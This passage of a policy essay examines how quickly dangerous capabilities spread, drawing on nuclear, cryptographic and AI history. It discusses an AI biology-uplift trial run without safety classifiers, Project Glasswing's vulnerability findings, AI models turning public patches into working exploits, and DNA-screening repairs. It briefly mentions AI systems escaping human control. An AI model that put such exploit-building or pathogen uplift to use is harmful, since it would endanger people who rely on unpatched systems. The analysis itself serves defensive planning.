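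Secrecy probably made this worse. Ouagrham-Gormley argues that covert programmes suffer most, because people who have to hide their work can't easily consult colleagues, hire specialists or compare results. An AI model could reduce this difficulty by answering questions at any hour for someone with no colleagues to ask, and using an open-weight model would leave no record with its developer.

George Mason University (2024) summarises a podcast in which Ouagrham-Gormley, who teaches there, argued that even AI does not overcome the barrier, because new tools create problems that require new expertise to solve. That was a reasonable reading of the history, but no earlier tool could suggest what went wrong in a failed experiment from a photograph of it.

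### A trial of AI help in the laboratory

By early 2025, models did very well on written tests of this kind of troubleshooting. OpenAI's o3 outscored 94% of expert virologists on questions in their own specialities, according to METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models. To find out whether such models would help beginners in the laboratory, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran a randomised trial with 153 people who had little laboratory experience. They assigned 76 to use the internet without AI and 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI.

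The participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They worked alone, with a harmless virus, on five tasks that together resembled the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers gave them goals and a stocked laboratory but no instructions, and the supply list included irrelevant items. The staff judging the results did not know which group each sample came from. The models ran without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests, so the trial also gives some idea of what an open-weight model of that strength would offer without safeguards.

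AI made no detectable difference to the main result, the share of people who completed all three central tasks. Four people in the AI group did so (5.2%), compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). The clearest difference was in keeping human cells alive and growing, which 68.8% of the AI group and 55.3% of the internet group managed. That difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance, but met it among participants who attended nearly every session. The AI group also succeeded at this task about six days sooner.

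People in the AI group tended to get further even when they did not finish. Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and for 21 of those steps, the completion rate was higher in the AI group. Pooling all the tasks after the trial, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The range includes no benefit, but it makes a several-fold improvement unlikely for these models and users.

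So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. If AI had doubled the odds of completing the central tasks, raising the completion rate from the internet group's 6.6% to about 12.3%, a trial of this size would have detected the improvement only 36% of the time.

The results partly conflict with the idea that practical skill was the main barrier. Specialists had thought that growing cells depended on judgement learned from a mentor, yet more than half of the internet group taught themselves to do it. Participants from both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, which suggests that video can convey some skills that written instructions can't. Very few people managed to assemble pieces of DNA, a task on which the models often gave wrong information about sequences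 and supplies. The models' users submitted a first request for materials sooner than the internet group did but were no more likely to request the right ones.

Bad information was therefore part of what stopped the AI group. A better model could correct it, so the result is less reassuring now than it was in the summer of 2025. The participants were also inexperienced at getting help from AI. About 40% of those with access to the models never uploaded an image, although heavier use did not predict success at growing cells. Nobody seems to have published a comparable trial with 2026 models.

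The trial also left out parts of a real attack that a beginner would find difficult. Participants did not have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or carry one task's product through to the next, and the researchers simplified the DNA task. A real project would be harder than the trial, with or without AI. Hong and colleagues therefore warn against treating their result as evidence that a beginner could complete such a project, or as an estimate of the worst that AI could enable.

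### Secrets made only of information

If a secret consists only of information, anyone who learns it or works it out independently can use it immediately, without needing a factory. Two discoveries in cryptography show how much the lifetime of such secrets can vary.

In older systems, two people who wanted to exchange coded messages first had to share a secret key. With public-key cryptography, each person instead publishes one key, which anyone can use to lock a message, and keeps secret a different key that unlocks it. James Ellis of GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, had the idea by 1970, and his colleague Clifford Cocks found a practical way to do it in 1973. GCHQ kept both results secret. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published the general idea in the United States in 1976, and Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman published a method much like Cocks's in 1977.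 None of them knew about the British work, which GCHQ acknowledged only in 1997.

The secret gave GCHQ a lead of about four years. That lead ended without a leak or a theft, as computer networks grew and more people had a reason to look for the same solution.

Differential cryptanalysis stayed secret much longer. It is a method of attacking a cipher by making small changes to its input and studying how the output changes. IBM researchers discovered it by 1974, while designing the cipher that became the American Data Encryption Standard. The National Security Agency already knew about it and asked them to keep it secret. Eli Biham and Adi Shamir discovered the method independently and published it around 1990. In 1994, Don Coppersmith of IBM confirmed that the cipher's designers had known about it.

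IBM used its secret knowledge of the attack to strengthen its cipher before anyone outside could try it. When Biham and Shamir tried the attack on the cipher, by then a standard, about sixteen years later, they found the cipher surprisingly resistant. Designers elsewhere could not defend against an attack they didn't know about, and several other ciphers, including the Japanese FEAL, turned out to be much weaker. Secrecy protected only the customers of those who knew about the attack, much as Project Glasswing did more for its members' software than for a small country's tax office.

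The American government also tried to restrict encryption that was already public. For much of the 1990s, companies could generally export mass-market software only with short keys, often of 40 bits. A 40-bit key has about a trillion possible values, few enough for a group of computers to try them all. Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free program with strong encryption, in 1991, and programmers outside the United States were improving it by the following year. The government opened a criminal investigation into PGP's release. It did not lift most of the export limits until 2000.

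Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan describe the export restrictions on encryption in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. Protesters printed the source code of an encryption algorithm on T-shirts, which showed how hard the restrictions were to enforce. Court rulings and government decisions eventually undid them, and encryption became the basis of online shopping and banking. While the restrictions lasted, people who obeyed them received weaker products. Some of the damage outlasted the policy. In 2015, researchers found that many websites still accepted the old export-strength encryption and that attackers could trick browsers into using it.

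Kapoor and Narayanan also describe a bill that Senator Dianne Feinstein introduced after the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing. Its first draft would have made it a crime to distribute bomb-making information on the internet. The version that became law covers only people who knowingly help someone commit a crime, so the government can punish some misuse without trying to withdraw information that is already public.

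By 2011, teams led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in the United States had produced versions of the H5N1 bird flu virus that could spread through the air between ferrets, which respond to flu much as people do. In December, an American advisory board asked the journals *Science* and *Nature* to leave out the details that would let others repeat the work. The idea was to share them only with researchers who needed them, but nobody had a workable system for deciding who qualified. The board changed its mind in March 2012 after reviewing revised papers. *Nature* published Kawaoka's in May and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

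The request therefore delayed publication by four to six months. It would have failed if only one of the two journals had agreed, since the two teams had reached similar results. Readers still needed a specialised laboratory and years of training to repeat the published experiments. In that respect the papers resembled the Nth Country design, whereas a reader of the 1977 encryption method needed only a computer to use it.

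### GPT-2 and GPT-3

OpenAI tried to slow the spread of a language model in 2019. It announced GPT-2 on 14 February and said that people might use it to produce misleading text on a large scale. The company first published only a small version, then larger ones in May and August, and the full model, with 1.5 billion parameters, on 5 November. By then OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

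By that date, OpenAI was no longer the only source of such a model. On 22 August, a little over six months after OpenAI announced its model, two recent Brown University graduates, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, had published their own version of the same size, which they estimated would cost about $50,000 in computing. The length of the delay depended on when the two decided to make the effort, because OpenAI had published most of what they needed to know and a small organisation could afford the computing.

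GPT-3 took longer to match. OpenAI described it in May 2020 and offered it only as a hosted model. With 175 billion parameters, it was more than a hundred times the size of GPT-2. In a 2022 study for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, Ben Cottier found that roughly two years passed before a comparable model was openly available. Meta shared one with approved researchers in May 2022, and that July an international group called BigScience published another, BLOOM, for anyone to download. Cottier thought the main obstacles for other developers were the cost of computing and the shortage of engineers who could run such large training projects.

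Some developers had overcome those obstacles much earlier. The South Korean company Naver announced a model of similar size in May 2021 but kept it private. So it took roughly the first year of the interval for another company to build such a model, and the second for anyone who had one to be willing to share it. The general lag has since shrunk to around four months by Epoch AI's main estimate, largely because several well-funded companies now routinely publish their weights.

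### What set each interval

The dates below mark different kinds of event. A country appears in the first row only if it tested a working weapon, while the flu results count as having spread once other scientists could read them.

| Technology | Who had it first | Who had it next | Interval | What set the interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | United States, 1945 | Soviet Union, 1949; Britain, 1952; France, 1960; China, 1964 | 4 years to the second country, 19 to the fifth | Making fissile material; practical skill; political choice |
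| Biological weapons | State programmes | Aum Shinrikyo tried in the early 1990s and failed | No success | Practical skill and organisation |
| Public-key cryptography | GCHQ, 1973 | American academics, 1977 | 4 years | Independent discovery |
| Differential cryptanalysis | IBM and the National Security Agency, by 1974 | Biham and Shamir, about 1990 | About 16 years | Secrecy, until independent discovery |
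| Strong encryption in free software (PGP) | American users, 1991 | Users abroad, by 1992 | About a year at most | Copying a file, despite export limits that lasted until 2000 |
| Details of the H5N1 experiments | Two research teams, 2011 | Readers of *Nature* and *Science*, May and June 2012 | 4 to 6 months after the request to withhold them | An advisory board's review |
| GPT-2 | OpenAI, February 2019 | Two graduates, August 2019 | 6 months | Effort and a modest computing budget |
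| GPT-3 | OpenAI, May 2020 | Meta and BigScience, May to July 2022 | About 2 years | Computing costs, scarce engineers and willingness to publish |

A physical obstacle explains much of the delay in the spread of nuclear weapons, but nothing comparable protects model weights once they exist. Weights are a file, so they spread the way PGP did. They also contain the results of the developer's skill. Soviet scientists who had Fuchs's description of the bomb still needed four years to learn what the Americans had learned by practice. Someone who steals a model's weights does not have to relearn how to train the model, just as a laboratory that buys a PCR machine does not have to recreate the inventor's technique. The thief needs suitable computers and enough engineering ability to run the model.

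The need for many advanced chips is a physical obstacle to building an equally good model from scratch, and it partly explains the two-year delay after GPT-3. But the obstacle shrinks as the cost of a given capability falls, and it disappears for everyone else once one developer publishes such a model.

Physical obstacles can also limit what a person does with a model, more so in biology than in hacking. Someone who wants to make a pathogen still needs materials, equipment and practical skill, so a downloaded model leaves them closer to the Nth Country physicists, who had a bomb design but no plutonium. Someone who wants to break into a network needs no further equipment once the model is running. The long nuclear interval is therefore a loose guide to biological misuse, since biological materials are much cheaper than nuclear ones. The cryptographic cases, in which the interval ranged from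 about one year to sixteen, are a closer guide to hacking.

### The secrets that nobody has found

A table of known cases makes secrecy look less effective than it is, because a secret usually enters the historical record when someone rediscovers, leaks or declassifies it. Differential cryptanalysis, for example, would not be in the table if nobody had reinvented it and IBM and the American government had stayed silent.

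Suppose governments began keeping ten secrets in 1970. Outsiders discover five of them after ten years, and the other five will last a hundred. A historian writing in 2026 can see only the first five and concludes that secrets last ten years on average, when the true average is 55. Statisticians can correct for this if they know how many secrets are still being kept, by counting each as lasting at least 56 years. The historian can't make this correction because nobody outside knows that the other five exist.

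The nuclear record suffers less from this problem because governments watched for failures as well as successes. Iraq spent heavily on a bomb, but Mackenzie and Spinardi report that it had not solved the problems of producing material or designing a weapon when it was defeated in 1991. Including countries that tried and failed makes the obstacle look larger than the five dates do.

Organisations that acquire a technology secretly distort the record in the opposite direction, making its spread look slower than it was. If a Soviet agency had discovered public-key cryptography in 1974 and told nobody, the real interval before a second organisation had it would have been one year instead of four. This matters to anyone worried about hostile governments, but less for estimating when ordinary criminals will get a capability, since they depend on somebody making it widely available.

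We can probably learn little about AI from the missing successes, because outsiders in those cases likely didn't know there was anything to look for. GCHQ and IBM hid even the existence of their discoveries. Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview but announced what it could do, so every competitor learned that the capability was achievable. The Nth Country physicists counted knowing that a bomb was possible among their advantages over the wartime scientists, who had not been sure. A developer that stayed silent might gain more time, but the owners of vulnerable systems would have no warning and could not use that time to repair them.

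### The dispute over the nuclear comparison

Prominent people have drawn lessons for AI from the control of nuclear technology. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) lists several of them before disagreeing. Sam Altman and others at OpenAI called for an agency on the scale of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind cited the same agency as an example, without fully endorsing the comparison. Bill Gates said in 2019 that AI and nuclear technology were unusual in being so promising and so dangerous.

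The best evidence offered for controlling AI chips like enriched uranium is how few companies supply them. TSMC in Taiwan makes most of the most advanced chips, using machines from a single Dutch manufacturer, ASML, and Nvidia dominates their design. Few industries have so few suppliers, and uranium is much more widespread than ASML's machines. If inspectors could account for these chips as they do for enriched uranium, governments might be able to limit who trains the most capable models.

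Critics reply that the limit would not hold. AI Frontiers cites reports of large-scale smuggling of Nvidia chips to China and predicts that Chinese companies will learn to make their own. More efficient training also means developers need fewer chips. Toner thinks export controls could realistically limit how many organisations can train frontier models, but considers them useless for stopping someone from stacking eight chips in a basement. The nuclear comparison is therefore a reasonable guide to slowing frontier development, but a poor one to containing a fixed capability.

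AI Frontiers also objects that AI is a general-purpose technology, while nuclear fission has few uses and supplies less than a tenth of the world's energy. Restricting uranium inconveniences hardly anyone, but restricting capable models would affect programmers, doctors and teachers. This objection is strong against tight controls on whole models, but weaker against removing or withholding one dangerous ability, provided the developer can separate it from the useful ones. That separation has proved harder for hacking than for biology.

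It also argues that a nuclear weapon changes a country's position all at once, whereas AI becomes more valuable gradually. That may be true of national power, but misuse can have a threshold too. A model that can guide a beginner through nine-tenths of an attack may cause no harm, but a slight improvement that lets it cover the rest may cause a great deal.

Kapoor and Narayanan put more weight on the difficulty of enforcement. Nuclear controls have required inspections, a treaty, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military force, and they have had some success because enriched uranium is a bottleneck. Governments also had to build that system only once. The two argue that AI has no such bottleneck, so controls would need constant tightening, and the next powerful digital technology would bring demands for more controls. The encryption limits support their argument, since the government burdened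 honest companies for years without keeping strong encryption from people abroad.

This history suggests that temporary restrictions can still be useful. The H5N1 request failed as a permanent measure but delayed publication for months, and IBM had a better cipher ready years before outsiders learned how to attack it. AI Frontiers accepts that export controls can give a country time before its competitors catch up, and says the policy question is then how to use that time.

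## Using the delay to prepare defences

Filtering, restricted access and export rules slow the spread of a dangerous capability, but they don't prepare anyone for it. Preparation falls mostly to people and organisations that don't train AI models, such as software maintainers, network operators and companies that make DNA to order.

### When the buffer opens and closes

Toner describes an adaptation buffer as the time between when people can clearly foresee what attackers will soon be able to do with AI and when that capability is widely available. Governments and developers can lengthen the buffer with limited restrictions that delay wide availability, which is why she values the habit of keeping the newest models private while open equivalents follow months or years later. Better forecasting also lengthens it, because people can foresee the capability sooner. Some companies run uplift trials,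 which measure how much a model helps people with a dangerous task, and a clear result lets defenders start preparing before the capability has fully developed.

In 2025, Toner thought that the buffer had already begun for models that help novices create known pathogens. She cited the safety documentation for Deep Research, a research tool released that February, in which OpenAI described its models as close to giving meaningful help. If open-weight models trailed by four to ten months in biology, as they do elsewhere, the buffer would have ended by the close of 2025. Yet the laboratory trial that summer found no clear benefit to beginners from the leading models, so the warning may have come well before the ability did. An early warning does less harm than a late one, because most of the preparations remain useful.

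For cybersecurity, Toner suggests using the delay to teach infrastructure operators about coming threats, build the best models into defensive software before attackers have equivalents, and plan how an economy would recover from a major attack. For biology, she suggests screening DNA orders, monitoring disease, stockpiling protective equipment and developing medicines that work against many viruses. She is not a specialist in either field and offers the list as a sketch.

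Toner concedes that the strategy fails if the buffer is too short or the work is too slow. The work might be too slow if several threats arrive at once and have to be handled with the same people and money. She also limits her argument to human misuse. She is much less confident that adaptation would work against AI systems that escape human control, because societies have no experience of that problem.

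### Delay as an end and as a means

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that defences can come too late because operators of critical infrastructure often leave known flaws unrepaired for years, sometimes indefinitely. If nobody can repair the targets in time, keeping the capability away from attackers looks like the only reliable protection. This is a serious argument for the threats it describes, but it doesn't answer Toner's objection about falling costs.

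In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan would put most of the effort into resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and adapt to it. They consider nonproliferation brittle because it depends on one chokepoint. A single breakthrough that made training much cheaper could defeat it, and the damage would be worse if governments had neglected other defences in the meantime.

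Their main precedent is the early internet. Worms that spread from computer to computer caused billions of dollars in damage. People responded with better browsers and operating systems, automated testing, faster patching and payments for reporting flaws, without restricting access to computers. Automated testing tools that anyone can download have found flaws faster than any human for years. These tools helped defenders more than attackers, partly because defenders had deeper access to the systems they were testing.

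The precedent is only partly reassuring. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that teenagers could for a time bring down major shopping sites and search engines, and that government action might have reduced the harm. Language models can also do more than those testing tools, since the best ones can turn a flaw into a working attack and then continue the attack across a network.

The three positions are closer than their labels suggest, and none of their proponents treats present defences as adequate. Toner could accept each measure that Hendrycks and his co-authors propose if it were part of a broader strategy, but not as a permanent way of keeping a fixed capability from everyone. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that testing models before release could give defenders more time and that restricting access might help in the short run. But they want stronger justification than Toner does for restrictions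 that are imposed before harm occurs, burden companies that did not cause it, or bypass normal lawmaking. They also want supporters of such measures to say in advance where they would stop, for example whether they would require approval for every new model.

Toner disagrees with Hendrycks and his co-authors about whether a restriction should have an end date. She finds that many people who call for nonproliferation, when pressed, want to delay open releases by a year or two so that defenders can adapt, which is nearly her own view. Hendrycks and his co-authors, however, want to prevent access indefinitely. Their case is strongest where no defence would be ready even after several years, and weakest where the repair takes weeks.

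Kapoor and Narayanan also explain why governments may choose restriction even when preparation would work better. Preparation needs legislation, funding and cooperation among many agencies, companies and local bodies. An American president can pressure a few AI companies without any of that.

### One attack from start to finish

Most defences do not involve changing a model. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) trace harm through five steps: a developer creates a capability, it spreads, someone uses it, the use causes an initial harm, and that harm leads to wider damage. Filtering and trusted access act on the first two steps. The paper uses "adaptation" for measures that start from the assumption that the attacker has the model. These measures aim to avoid the harmful use, defend against the initial harm or remedy the damage.

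Suppose a criminal group downloads an open-weight model and uses it to write emails that trick employees of a regional electricity company into revealing their passwords. The company can make this harder by keeping staff names and contact details off its website, and governments can make it riskier for the group by agreeing to pursue such groups across borders. These are avoidance measures because they work before anyone sends an email.

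Some phishing emails will still arrive, but training helps employees recognise them and software can flag suspicious messages. If only a few people can operate the control systems, and each important command needs a colleague's approval, an attacker cannot cut the power with one stolen password. Other electricity companies can block the same attackers sooner if the first company shares what it has learned. Bernardi and colleagues class such measures as defence.

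If the group does cause a blackout, the harm depends on the remedies in place. Hospitals with working generators can keep treating patients, engineers who have rehearsed restarting the grid can restore it sooner, and a compensation scheme spreads the cost.

The effects of measures at different steps multiply. Suppose, for illustration, that the group would attack ten companies a year and every attack would succeed, causing a five-day blackout each time, or 50 days in total. If avoidance deters four attacks, defence stops two-thirds of the remaining six, and better recovery cuts each blackout to one day, only two days of blackout remain. Together the measures reduce the total twenty-five-fold, though none alone would reduce it more than fivefold. The result would be worse if one failure disabled several protections, as when an intruder with an administrator's password also erases the backups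 needed for recovery.

Remedies undo less of the harm from a biological attack than from a blackout, which ends when the power returns. Treatment cannot bring back people who have died, and an infection may keep spreading while hospitals respond. Governments therefore have more reason to invest in the earlier steps, such as making dangerous DNA hard to obtain.

### What Project Glasswing found and fixed

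Anthropic created Project Glasswing to give defenders a head start with Mythos Preview. At the launch in April 2026, Anthropic warned that securing the world's software might take years, while AI capabilities would probably advance substantially within months. Mythos Preview had already found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. It had also found a 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times. Developers have fixed both flaws.

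Anthropic says that it and about 50 partners had found more than ten thousand serious vulnerabilities by late May. CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* reports that, in a later survey, partners had found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities of all severities between April and July. Anthropic's own search of open-source programs found another 5,500 up to October. More than 33,000 were rated high or critical.

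The number of patches is far smaller. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti* reports just over 9,300, about one for every fourteen vulnerabilities. This ratio is rough, because one patch may fix several flaws and only 33 organisations supplied data. Outsiders also cannot check it, because companies such as Microsoft and Cisco often fix their own products without announcing it, as Cornelißen's *Glasswing* (2026) points out.

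Repairs to open-source software are easier to track because Anthropic (2026) publishes a dashboard that shows each stage, from a model first flagging a possible flaw to the finished repair.

| Stage, as of 2 November 2026 | Findings |
|---|---|
| Possible vulnerabilities flagged by Claude models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers, with or without outside review | 5,087 |
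| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

Maintainers had patched about 12% of the reported vulnerabilities. By May they had patched 75 of the 530 serious ones, or 14%, so the share had not risen in five months, although the two figures cover different severities and many of the later reports were recent. The 629 patches since April average about 90 a month. At that rate, patching the rest of the vulnerabilities already reported would take another four years.

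Patching is slow mainly because too few people are available to do it. Serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average. Many open-source maintainers are volunteers, and some asked Anthropic to slow down. Companies repairing their own code moved much faster. Anthropic says customers of a separate Anthropic tool used a less capable public model to patch over 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks. Mozilla fixed 271 in a single Firefox release after testing Mythos Preview. Adding staff to open-source projects might now improve security more than improving the model further.

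The technology news site TNW (2026) reported in August that Anthropic was offering $35 million in credits for open-source security. The grants cover patching, automating patching in a way other projects can copy, and designs that eliminate whole classes of attack. The credits pay for computing, but a person still has to approve each patch.

The security company VulnCheck judges the project much more harshly. Its *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts only 217 fixes among the 7,349 entries visible in Anthropic's public ledger, a count that leaves out many repairs included in the 629. VulnCheck also infers from some 1,650 duplicates that other people are finding the flaws while Anthropic waits to report them. But Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate in the ledger as a flaw that Anthropic had recorded twice, so the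 duplicates are not evidence that others have found the same flaws.

Other parts of the criticism are better supported. The developers of curl, a program for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports from Anthropic's automatic scanner as not being vulnerabilities, and confirmed six as low severity. Those reports had not gone through human review, so they don't contradict the 94% confirmation rate among reviewed findings, but they do show how a developer of AI tools can leave the checking to busy volunteers.

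VulnCheck adds that attackers are known to have used only two of 442 published vulnerabilities credited to Anthropic, which it takes as a sign that the danger is exaggerated. But the number would also be low if maintainers fixed the flaws before attackers found them, so it can't show whether VulnCheck is right.

### How a fix starts a clock

A patch protects a computer only after someone installs it. The developer corrects the program's code, then includes the correction in a release, which users install later. In an open-source program, the corrected code is often public before the release, so anyone who studies the correction can learn where the flaw is while most users still have it.

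To limit this risk, Mozilla restricts access to reports of repaired security flaws until most users have updated, according to its *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2025 Q3* (2025). This hides the explanation of the flaw but not the change to the code. Working out the flaw from that change used to take expertise that few people had, which gave some protection to users who were slow to update.

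AI models have removed much of that protection. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that the open-weight model GLM-5.3 had turned Firefox fixes that were public but not yet delivered to users into working exploits for six releases, at a cost of roughly $1,000 each. *Открытая ИИ-модель GLM 5.3 научилась вскрывать браузер Firefox* (2026), a Russian account of the research, adds that each exploit took the model 12 to 48 hours. Visiting a web page was enough to let the attacker read a file on the victim's computer.

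According to the same account, the model also used an unpublished flaw in every case, which Mozilla closed on 27 October after Epoch's researchers reported it. So the experiment does not show that the public fixes alone would have been enough. A similar attempt on Chrome failed after about $100,000 of computing, though a stronger model might succeed.

Keeping source code private does not stop a model from turning patches into exploits. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview 18 recent Firefox patches, and it built working exploits for eight of them. When given 21 patches for the core of Windows, whose source code is private, it built eight exploits that took full control of a computer. Anthropic's public models could also build some exploits when the company switched off their safeguards.

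Each published fix therefore starts a short race, within the longer one, between attackers and the organisations that need to install it. Suppose an attacker needs two days to exploit the flaw that a fix reveals, and a hospital takes 30 days to test and install the fix. The hospital is exposed for 28 days, even though it is following its normal procedure. If AI helps developers publish five times as many fixes, the hospital faces five times as many of these periods of exposure. Finding more flaws can therefore make systems that are slow to update less safe for a time, even though it makes well-maintained ones safer.

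Waiting to publish a software flaw is risky because somebody else may find it. Help Net Security's *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* (2026) reports that Anthropic is seeing this happen more often. For reports sent from January 2027, the company will disclose serious flaws after 30 days instead of 90. Once a patch exists, it will publish full technical details after 30 days instead of 45. It will negotiate longer periods for critical infrastructure and other software that is hard to update.

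The shorter deadline suits organisations that can meet it but puts pressure on those that can't. Epoch's researchers recommend shortening the time between publishing a fix and delivering it, and publishing fixes separately when an attacker could combine the flaws they repair. Both measures give users more of the available time without requiring anyone to restrict a model.

### Repairing gene-synthesis screening before announcing the flaw

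Biologists have shown that defenders can sometimes fix a weakness before attackers know about it. Many laboratories order custom DNA from gene-synthesis companies, and the more careful companies screen each order against known dangerous sequences. In 2023, a team led by Microsoft researchers found that AI protein-design tools could produce altered versions of dangerous proteins that screening programs often missed.

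The team worked entirely on computers and did not make the proteins. Before publishing, it spent about ten months working confidentially with synthesis companies, screening developers and biosecurity specialists. The corrected screening programs caught about 97% of the altered versions judged most likely to keep their function. The researchers described the work in a preprint in December 2024, and *Science* published it in October 2025. They still withheld the most sensitive data, and an independent biosecurity organisation decides who may see it.

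In this case the head start came from keeping the weakness secret rather than from restricting a model, since the protein-design tools were already freely available. Secrecy works only until someone else notices the weakness, and the team could not know how long that would take. The repair was also unusually manageable because a few screening programs check many orders. Correcting one program protects every company that uses it, whereas an ordinary software patch has to reach every vulnerable computer.

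The remaining 3% matter, and so do companies that don't screen. Someone whom a careful company refuses can look for a less careful one, so the protection depends on rules that cover the whole industry. Those rules have moved slowly:

- In the United States, President Biden's executive order on AI in October 2023 led to a screening framework that tied federal research money to the use of companies that screen. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to replace the framework within 90 days, and the deadline passed without a replacement.
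- Britain published screening guidance in October 2024, but it is voluntary.
- The European Commission proposed compulsory screening in December 2025, as part of a law on biotechnology that still needed the approval of the European Parliament and member states.

None of these had made screening compulsory by the start of 2026, more than two years after Biden's order, whereas the technical repair took ten months.

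### Which defences fit into the time

A delay is useful for a given defence if the work can finish, or at least make good progress, before the capability spreads. If the work starts when the first capable model appears, the period of exposure is D − L, the time the defence needs minus the lag. If it starts S months later, the period becomes

exposure = S + D − L

or zero if the result is negative. Restrictions increase L. Forecasting reduces S, and can make it negative if defenders start before the first capable model exists. A ten-month repair with a six-month lag leaves four months of exposure if work starts with the model, and none if it starts four months earlier. A good forecast can therefore be worth as much as four months of successful restriction.

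Past emergencies give some idea of D. In March 2017, Microsoft published a patch for a Windows flaw that the WannaCry attack exploited two months later. The attack still disrupted about a third of NHS hospital trusts in England, because they had not installed the patch everywhere. Some NHS computers were running Windows XP, three years after Microsoft ended regular support for it. Replacing such a machine can mean replacing the scanner or laboratory instrument it controls.

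The Covid-19 pandemic shows how quickly some medical defences can be prepared. In early 2020, 3M doubled its production of protective masks in about two months, but expected to need another year to double it again. Britain authorised the first fully tested Covid-19 vaccine just under eleven months after scientists published the virus's genome. The previous record for developing a new vaccine was about four years.

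| Defence | Time needed | Fits into a lag of 4 to 10 months? |
|---|---|---|
| Writing a patch for a serious flaw | About two weeks on average in Project Glasswing | Yes, if enough people are available |
| Installing patches across a health service | Over two months in many NHS trusts in 2017 | Partly |
| Replacing old computers and the equipment they control | More than three years in some cases | No |
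| Correcting DNA-screening software | About ten months | Only at the long end |
| Making DNA screening compulsory | More than two years so far | No |
| Increasing the supply of protective masks | Two months to double, another year to double again | Partly |
| Authorising a vaccine against a new virus | Eleven months, in the fastest case | No |

The comparison overstates how much the delay helps with vaccines, because nobody can design a vaccine for a specific new virus until the virus appears. Those eleven months therefore begin with the outbreak, not with the model. During the buffer, defenders can build factories, prepare trials and develop vaccines that work against whole families of viruses.

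Partial progress has value too. Suppose that half of the systems still exposed receive a fix every h months. After t months the share still exposed is

exposed share = 2^(−t/h)

For software with an h of two months, 25% of systems remain exposed after four months and 12.5% after six, so two more months of delay halve the number of targets. For old equipment with an h of two years, the share falls only from 89% to 84% over the same period. Old hospital equipment would therefore benefit far more from a faster replacement programme than from two extra months. For a browser with an h of one week, almost all users are safe well before four months, so further delay protects very few more. A short extension helps most where defences are being deployed at a moderate pace.

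### The defender with the better model

Some people think this rush to prepare defences is unnecessary. If defenders always have the newest models, they can use them to stop attackers who have older ones. A defender with next year's model would find flaws before an attacker with today's model could, or design a vaccine for any virus that today's model could help create.

Software security offers some support for the argument. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* argues that attackers have long had an advantage because they could spend months searching for a single flaw that defenders missed. That advantage shrinks when finding flaws takes little effort. Mozilla had found no kind of vulnerability that humans could detect but Mythos Preview could not, and none that an elite human researcher could not have detected. If a program has a limited number of flaws, its developers can remove most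 of them before anyone attacks.

Schneier (2026), in *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox*, agrees that the technology favours defenders, but only if they can write patches and deliver them quickly. Firefox updates itself on most people's computers, but a hospital scanner or a water company's control system may go years without an update, and some devices never get one because the manufacturer has gone out of business. A better model will find more of these systems' flaws, but nobody will repair them.

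The attacker can gain the advantage, because a weaker open-weight model can start from the published fix, as GLM-5.3 did with Firefox. A fix found by the defender's better model still helps everyone who updates promptly, but it also reveals the weakness in every system that hasn't been updated.

In biology, a better model might design a candidate vaccine in days, but trials, manufacturing and distribution would still take months. Toner accepts that defending with the best models can work to some extent in some cases. She treats it as one part of using the buffer and doesn't think it replaces the other preparations.

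Defenders without privileged access can already use capable models. Axios reports that Z.ai says its GLM models have found more than 2,400 security flaws, over 1,000 of them serious. The same report describes hackers using open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government. Both sides will have such tools, so the outcome depends heavily on who can act on the results first.

Systems that nobody can update need defences other than patches. Anthropic recommends stricter default settings, a second proof of identity at login and detailed logs that help staff notice an intruder. An operator can also disconnect a vulnerable machine from the internet or put it on a separate network. A hospital could take some of these steps within a four-month buffer, years before it could afford to replace a scanner that cannot be updated.
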